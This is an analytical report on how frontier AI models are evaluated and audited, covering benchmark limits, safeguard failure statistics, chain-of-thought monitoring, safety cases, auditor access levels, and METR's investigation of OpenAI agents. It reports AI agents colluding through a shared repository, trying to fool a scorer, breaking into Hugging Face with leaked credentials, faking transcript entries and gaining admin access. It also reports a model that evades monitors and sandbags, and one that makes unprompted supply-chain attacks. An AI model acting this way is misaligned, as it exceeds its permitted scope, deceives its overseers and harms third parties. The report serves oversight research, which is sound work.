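To locate a model's limits, a test needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Tests are running out of tasks that the most capable models can't do. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. The Decoder reported that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. OpenAI claims that Astra has reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3, of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 (98 percent) and of ExploitBench (100 percent). A score at the ceiling can show that a model has crossed a threshold within the test's range, but not that it is below a higher threshold.

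Flawed test items matter most when models score near the maximum. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 5 of a benchmark's 100 questions. A model that scores 40 percent has clearly failed many questions, so the errors hardly matter. But a model that answered every question correctly would score only 95 percent, and a weaker model that had memorized the faulty answers could score higher. METR's cheating cases are also partly due to flawed items, since a task that lets the model access the expected answer does not test the intended skill.

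The time-horizon scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator that extrapolated from progress below 30 minutes would expect models to reach the next threshold earlier than they will.

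Testers can write harder tasks, but those tasks take a lot of work. Timing a single 16-hour task takes a person at least two working days, and a reliable estimate needs several people. Open-ended tasks also need human judges. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite in November 2026. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

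Some critics think that tests of this sort overstate what models can do at work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones: a computer could mark every task automatically, none involved other agents, and few penalized mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that the need for automatic marking favors clear-cut problems over messy ones. Evidence from inside OpenAI supports these critics considerably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. If METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol applied to this work, agents would complete more than half of the tasks in both ranges. The rate also varied with the type of work, from 79 percent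 for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

OpenAI's tasks and METR's are too different to calculate a conversion rate between them. The gap between benchmark results and real-world performance may also be smaller for the dangers that concern regulators. A cyberattack is more like a benchmark task than managing a research project is, because the attacker can see whether it worked and try again.

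### A realistic trial

The most realistic way to test whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory is to have them do laboratory work with and without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other 77 could use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance on five tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

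Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the completion of three core tasks, before the trial began. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter, raised it to more than two and a half times what it would have been, or had any effect in between.

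Whether this result is reassuring depends on the permitted uplift, which was 6 with the invented inputs in the previous section, or 1.5 with a higher baseline. The whole interval is below 6, so the trial would support releasing those models under that limit, but it would be inconclusive under a limit of 1.5.

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. At the rates they actually found, the trial was too small and had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result of "no significant difference" is therefore consistent with a real difference that the trial was likely to miss.

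Other measures were less reassuring. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. A pooled analysis of all five tasks, devised after the results were in, estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

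These results are weaker evidence than the main measure, which the researchers fixed in advance, but they are still useful because partial progress provides information that a handful of completions does not.

Elicitation was a problem here too. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial measured what novices got from the models in mid-2025, and people with more practice might have got more. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

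The sessions totaled almost 24,000 scheduled hours of laboratory time, and the paper appeared six months after they ended. A regulator that required this standard of evidence for every release would either delay each model for most of a year or rely on results from older models.

### Rare failures

Evaluators look for one genuine success when they test a capability, but when they test a safeguard they need to know how often it fails. A short test can easily miss failures that are rare but still common enough to matter.

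Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to get past a filter and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The tester can be 95 percent confident that the filter fails less than about 1 percent of the time. A service with a failure rate of 1 percent would have about 10,000 failures in a million sessions, so the clean test is compatible with a very leaky filter. For larger numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same bound:

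| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | About 100 |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in a million | About 1 |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support a bound of 1 in 10,000 to about 47,000. If a system card reports "no failures" without the number of trials, the reader can't calculate a bound.

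The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but in practice they seldom are. A tester might write 30 different requests and try each ten times. If the filter always responds to the same request in the same way, the 300 trials provide no more information than 30 would, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to almost 10 percent. This mistake is easy to make with automated testing, since a computer can generate thousands of variations on a few ideas.

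The trials also have to resemble real use. An attacker does not pick requests at random, and can try the same service repeatedly. With a 1 percent chance on each independent attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Similarly, a model that takes an unwanted action once in 10,000 steps will do so in about one in ten sessions of 1,000 steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Running more trials of the old tests might have narrowed the bound without revealing these failures.

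Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, so good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of good behavior in use than one would infer from the number of clean trials.

### Reading a model's reasoning

When a test finds no misbehavior, evaluators can look further by reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting or answering. A monitor, either a person or another AI model, searches this text for warning signs, such as a plan to deceive the user. The text can show whether the model solved a task honestly, and sometimes why it behaved well.

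METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring because it was fairly overt and OpenAI had itself detected and reported incidents. OpenAI had also refrained from training the model against its chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. METR inferred that OpenAI would probably catch worse tendencies too. It added that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. Fewer detected incidents are therefore good news only if the monitor still works as well as before.

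OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, states that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". The Stack reported that the model's system card describes the decrease as "substantial". Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes do the same with certain sabotage tasks.

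OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Better behavior probably accounts for some of that drop, since Astra was also less likely to break security and safety restrictions in other tests. But OpenAI announced fewer flags and weaker monitorability on the same day, and an outsider can't tell from the totals how much of the drop in flags is due to misbehavior being harder to detect.

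A model's written reasoning could become even weaker evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra alarmed several safety experts. In this design, a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without writing it down. The experts worried less about Astra than about competitors extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. OpenAI says that preserving monitorability remains a core goal, but it also wants auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Those techniques would require access to a model's internals.

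### Safety cases

Because no single test can show that a model is safe enough, researchers and some developers have turned to safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British regulators formally introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965, and other hazardous industries adopted it later. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches and templates for them.

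If a model might help novices make weapons, the developer's main claim could be that releasing it keeps the added risk within a stated tolerance. To support this, the developer might cite Hong's trial and argue that the model offers too little help to matter. That argument assumes that the new model is no more helpful than models from mid-2025 and that attackers would use it no better than the novices in the trial did. Both assumptions are doubtful for a model released in late 2026. If the developer writes them down, an outsider can see where the argument is weak, which the trial result alone would not show.

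A safety case can also combine evidence to support a claim that nobody could test directly. Suppose a model has three safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million attempts. Testing that rate directly would take about 3 million trials without a failure. Testing each safeguard separately would take only a few hundred such trials to roughly support the 1-in-100 figure. But the combined estimate depends on independence. If one trick defeats all three safeguards, the combined failure rate could be close to 1 in 100.

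Feakins and colleagues, who specialize in safety engineering, support safety cases but think that AI researchers use the term without following enough of the method. In aviation, they argue, an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Most safety cases for frontier AI begin when the model is finished, and present it as safe because the developer can't find problems with it. That inference is still weak, even when a safety case sets it out in more detail. Feakins and colleagues also criticize a published template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two.

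Safety engineers call the worst outcome "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk, from the start of development until the system is retired.

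Starting earlier would make a safety case more informative, but the developer would still choose the claims and the evidence, and it wants to conclude that the model is safe. Under an influential proposal, reviewers would also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Adding a risk case would still address one-sided argument better than lengthening the safety case, as long as whoever writes it can see the evidence the developer left out.

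## What an outside checker needs to see

How much a checker needs to see depends on the claim. Anyone with an account can show that a chatbot gives instructions for making a poison. Only the developer can grant the access needed to find out whether the model could do so with its filters off, or whether managers read the test results before approving its release.

Researchers usually sort access by depth. A tester with black-box access sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access adds all of them, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to materials such as documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

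### From the public product to the minutes of a meeting

A tester who queries the public product can refute a claim such as "this service never gives instructions for making nerve agents" with a single answer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. A tester with an ordinary account also doesn't have to trust the developer about which version is on sale. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that this evidence has serious limits. The product's filters can hide the model's capabilities, usage limits may prevent a tester from running enough trials, and the test comes too late to affect the release decision.

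To check a developer's claim that its model is too weak to help a novice make a weapon, testers need to switch off the filters and try a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testing the public product isn't enough, because a capable model behind a good filter may give a novice no more help than a weak model would.

Testers who can read the model's raw reasoning can check whether a low score reflects a real limit or a refusal to try, although that text may become less revealing, as with GPT-6 Astra. Testers can also use log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word or piece of a word. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beginning its answer with a forbidden word. A tester who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing that word at least once, but one query is enough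 to read the figure from the full log-probabilities. Logs of the developer's own tests can support its claim that it ran a test on a particular version as many times as it reported.

A tester with access to a model's weights and internal activity can check whether the model has lost a dangerous ability or has only stopped displaying it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. A tester who can fine-tune the model can check whether dangerous abilities resurface. Internal activity can also support a claim that something is absent. If a developer says its model doesn't adapt its answers to a user's politics, a tester using only queries can support the claim only by collecting examples in which it didn't. It is stronger evidence if a classifier can't determine from the model's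 internal activity whether the user is liberal or conservative, because the model can't adapt its answers to information it doesn't represent.

None of this shows how the company made its decisions. To check whether the safety team saw the results before the release and could have stopped it, an auditor needs the decision records and interviews with the people involved. Developers sometimes offer a signed statement instead. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR still had to take OpenAI's word for this, although someone can be held responsible if such a statement turns out to be false.

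Access also has to last long enough. The European Union's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

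### Whether queries are enough

In early 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that outsiders had too little access to the most advanced AI models to check them properly. As far as the public knew, developers that allowed outside examination had given only black-box access and a few documents. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues' most telling evidence was that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, were developed on open ones. Researchers with full access to an open model used it to calculate inputs that broke the safeguards, then tried the same inputs on the closed models.

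Developers have since given outside checkers more access, in some cases including reasoning traces and longer test periods, but Charnock and colleagues still found it inconsistent in January 2026. Researchers have begun to measure how much auditors gain from deeper access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho used small neural networks called probes as stand-ins for auditors. They varied each probe's size, its number of queries and how much of the model it could access.

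The value of access depended heavily on the question. In one task, the probes estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can see without deeper access.

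Another task was to detect lies by four large language models that had been instructed to deceive. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how reliably they ranked a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internal layers. They averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to the layer closest to the output, and 0.98 with that layer and 3,000 transcripts. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average.

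These figures support the 2024 argument, but only for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer than usual, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Better methods might do more with the same access. Still, an auditor with white-box access and a tool that works on known lies could easily give false reassurance about unfamiliar ones.

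### Four levels of assurance

An audit report should therefore state its AI Assurance Level (AAL), on the four-level scale that Brundage and colleagues propose.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors take on trust | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions with filters on or off, reasoning traces, a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | They found no glaring problem in one system |
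| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some model internals, samples of logs, safety cases, decision records, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | In the areas examined, the company ran the tests it reported and followed its own procedures |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
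| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the designers of the checks | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

The important division is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes and sloppiness, and at AAL-2 they can also catch a company reporting only its favorable test results, but they are unlikely to detect a determined fraud at either level.

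Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI because auditors can already do it and have run early pilots. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, where a missed problem would matter most. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, and they examine the company's wider practices as well as its individual systems. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect intellectual property.

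The paper's cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for AAL-2. Both are small compared with the cost of a large training run, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a leading developer.

AAL-4 is meant for situations where each party assumes the other will cheat, such as a US-China agreement on AI safety. It would require records across a developer's whole infrastructure that nobody could alter unnoticed, hardware-based proof of what the developer's chips had been running, and audit teams that shared no tools or suppliers. Brundage and colleagues judged it infeasible at the time of writing and guessed that it might be ready in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

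### What developers stand to lose

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters. Shallower access can also leak secrets. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, even unintentionally. Some of the material is dangerous, such as test transcripts that discuss particular pathogens, or a helpful-only model that would assist with a cyberattack. Audits also take up staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the evaluators end up testing something different from what the company sells.

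The usual reply is that auditors can examine a secret without taking it away. Casper and colleagues propose an interface through which auditors run white-box tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The interface needs careful design because some combinations of internal readings would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so they suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests. For work that needs unrestricted access, auditors could come to the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues also point out that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. That is probably true, but it answers only part of the objection, because an auditor's account gives thieves another way in even if the auditor is honest.

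Developers can also share different information with different recipients. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers send details of training methods and upcoming training runs only to government, but share information on risks and safeguards with government, independent experts and other participating developers. They concede that the two categories overlap, since a new technique for making a model behave safely, for example, may also be a commercial advantage.

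### The Access–Risk Matrix

The British defense think tank RUSI has tried to match each kind of access to the dangers it creates. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, in a project that Google supported. Their Access–Risk Matrix lists kinds of access down one side and security risks across the top. They rate a risk high if the attack would be significantly harder without that access, medium if the access meaningfully helps the attacker, and low if it contributes little. These are some of the ratings:

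| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading model internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing model internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

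Even query access carries a medium risk of theft, because a competitor can train an imitation on a model's answers. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall, so an auditor who only needs to read one internal layer, as in the lie-detection task, should not receive it.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and some of the attacks are still hypothetical. They also rate only the risks of access, so a developer could cite the matrix to refuse a request without considering what the auditor would have found. If used fairly, the matrix helps developers and auditors choose precautions. To prevent theft, the paper recommends logs of every session, security screening of evaluators, and computing environments from which nobody can export files. It also recommends credentials that expire automatically, in case accounts are forgotten.

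It also recommends secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that keep data hidden even from whoever operates the machine. Enclaves can also hide the auditor's test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its model on them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this kind of arrangement on Nvidia H100 chips, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials so far involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

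### Models the public never sees

Developers use some models internally before releasing them, and others only internally. Staff may have a version without the public filters, or let it act on the company's own systems with permissions no customer would get. An auditor could correctly find the public product well controlled and still miss a much riskier internal system. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness" and want auditors to examine the company as a whole.

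The Hugging Face attack and the new failures in OpenAI's model for long tasks both arose where the public had no access. Goyal and colleagues report that even the outside researchers who investigated the attack could not query the main model involved.

To check a claim about internal use, an auditor needs a list of the developer's models, what each is allowed to do, who monitors it, and how much computing power it uses. An auditor can conclude almost nothing about these matters from an AAL-1 audit of a public product. AAL-2 auditors can examine the internal systems they know about, but the developer could leave a model off the list, and auditors would need other evidence to find it.

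### Checks that need less trust

An auditor also needs to confirm that the audited model is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues include this check at AAL-2, using statistical signatures. Roughly, the auditor gives the audited and deployed models the same inputs and compares the patterns in their outputs. A match gives little evidence about the filters, instructions and tools around the model, which the developer can change without changing the weights, so the auditor has to check those separately and keep checking them.

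A dishonest developer might also tamper with the answers it sends to an auditor. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, where the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input. Probes given only the final yes-or-no predictions scored 0.5, no better than guessing. Probes given every internal layer averaged roughly 0.7. The layer closest to the input helped noticeably, perhaps because it retains information about the input that later layers lose. These were toy models, and a score of 0.7 would still leave many false answers undetected.

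Compute accounting could reveal a hidden model. An auditor estimates how much computation a developer's chips could have done, subtracts the training runs and other uses it declared, and asks about the rest. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40 percent of that capacity over 90 days (all invented figures). The total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

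If the developer has declared 2.8 × 10^25, about 3 × 10^24 is unaccounted for, which is too little for a hidden training run above the European threshold of 10^25. But if the chips ran at 50 percent of capacity, the total is 3.9 × 10^25 and about 1.1 × 10^25 is unaccounted for, which is enough for such a run.

The result therefore depends on the usage figure, which an auditor should get from someone other than the developer where possible. A cloud company that rents out the chips will have its own billing and usage records, and electricity consumption gives a rougher check. The calculation would miss any chips the auditor doesn't know about. Brundage and colleagues describe compute accounting as technically challenging and expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute largely on trust. They include a full version at AAL-3, which they thought might be possible in early 2027.

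Usage records show how much computation took place, but not what it was for. Cryptographers are working on "proofs of training", which would tie a finished model to the data and computation that produced it. A related method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a developer prove a statement about a model or dataset without revealing either. In principle, a developer could prove that a model with secret weights got a certain score on a test, though not that the test was any good. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient on large computations before developers can rely on them at scale.

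Hardware attestation is further from being usable as a check on a whole company. A chip would sign a record of the software it was running, and an auditor could compare that record with what the developer declared. The auditor would then have to trust the chip, so Brundage and colleagues propose taking apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering.

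## What outside checks have found so far

Outside checkers have had very different amounts of access. Some have read one document and questioned its authors, while others have worked inside a developer's offices. The best-documented case is the investigation of OpenAI's agents after their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the attack and the limits of the investigators' work.

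### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified vulnerability and bring back a "flag", a string that proved it had got in. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the specified way, so many agents had an impossible task.

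OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same repository. On July 8, one agent started leaving messages there by creating folders, and within a few hours more than 50 others had joined. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

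Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that got its flag by the wrong route. They spent the next days looking for ways to fool the scorer. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the agents began searching that company's systems for clues about the scorer. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Some noted in their reasoning that it was out of scope or unethical, but this very rarely stopped them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up the check on transcripts, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

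### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation limited to seven questions about the agents' behavior between June 26 and July 13. OpenAI chose the dates and added one of the questions, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behavior. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behavior arose in training, and how good the company's planned remedies were. It also left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

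Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They had planned two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six there, over three visits, because the evidence they first received was incomplete. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search for the name of the message board.

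METR then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in its dataset for the agents that wrote them. It concluded that the agents in the dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Other auditors should copy this step, because it let METR estimate how much was missing instead of trusting OpenAI's selection. METR still had to rely on OpenAI for the copy of the board.

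METR had to consider whether the agents had altered the records, in addition to the usual audit concern that the company had. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had faked some entries, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests. By July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it. METR thinks the agents probably didn't change the messages but could not rule it out.

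Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the three investigators could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although the same model had taken part in the attack. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR took no payment from OpenAI, as is its policy for all its risk assessments. The credits alone were worth as much as Brundage and colleagues expect a whole audit at their lowest assurance level to cost.

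GPT-5.6 Sol was unreliable at reading the data. It left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and METR took some time to notice. Its summary of another case did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. METR didn't catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if it had. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt himself called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", and quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge on the "completely inadequate human time" available. METR responds that nobody could have investigated this much data in the time without AI.

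These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The message count comes from the board's own records, and METR could test how complete its set of transcripts was. The agents' motives are less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, but METR did not have time to inspect those classifications in detail.

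In July, METR had said that a thorough investigation of such an incident would require investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's summary. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth but could not run the internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They could therefore describe what the agents did but not estimate how often the model would do it again.

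OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report had more than 100. METR could say whether a removal mattered, and it stated that, apart from the cases it noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admitted that its investigators knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions. Other evaluators have told California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they too have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in", as quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

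### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. For a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, METR (2025) saw unredacted internal material, received written answers and interviewed key employees. Its review of a 2026 report shows that such access can add to a review.

In February 2026, Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

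METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with this survey. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 40 percent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 1 percent. Anthropic told employees in the survey's introduction that it would use the survey to help rule the threshold in or out. Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted those five to ask what they meant. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic's correspondence with METR showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

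METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any key field, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. But a reviewer deciding whether to allow the release would not have had the evidence from public use.

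METR began its review on March 6 and sent Anthropic two final versions on April 27. One assessed the risk report as it stood, and the other allowed for the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, including to the claim about the survey. Anthropic removed nothing, although it had the right to veto publication.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, from August, according to its own list of publications (METR, 2026). It published its review of the section on automated research on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, but the dates alone don't show that METR's review led to the announcement.

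### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release under agreements that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes as voluntary. A comparison of companies' practices by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives the terms of one such test. The UK institute received an early snapshot of a model on September 22, 2025, and tested it for signs of misalignment, such as attempts at self-preservation. It also removed key features of the test environment to see what had produced the results. Evaluators could publish their findings independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them.

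In September 2026, the institute reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web, the institute tested Astra in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside its task, without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

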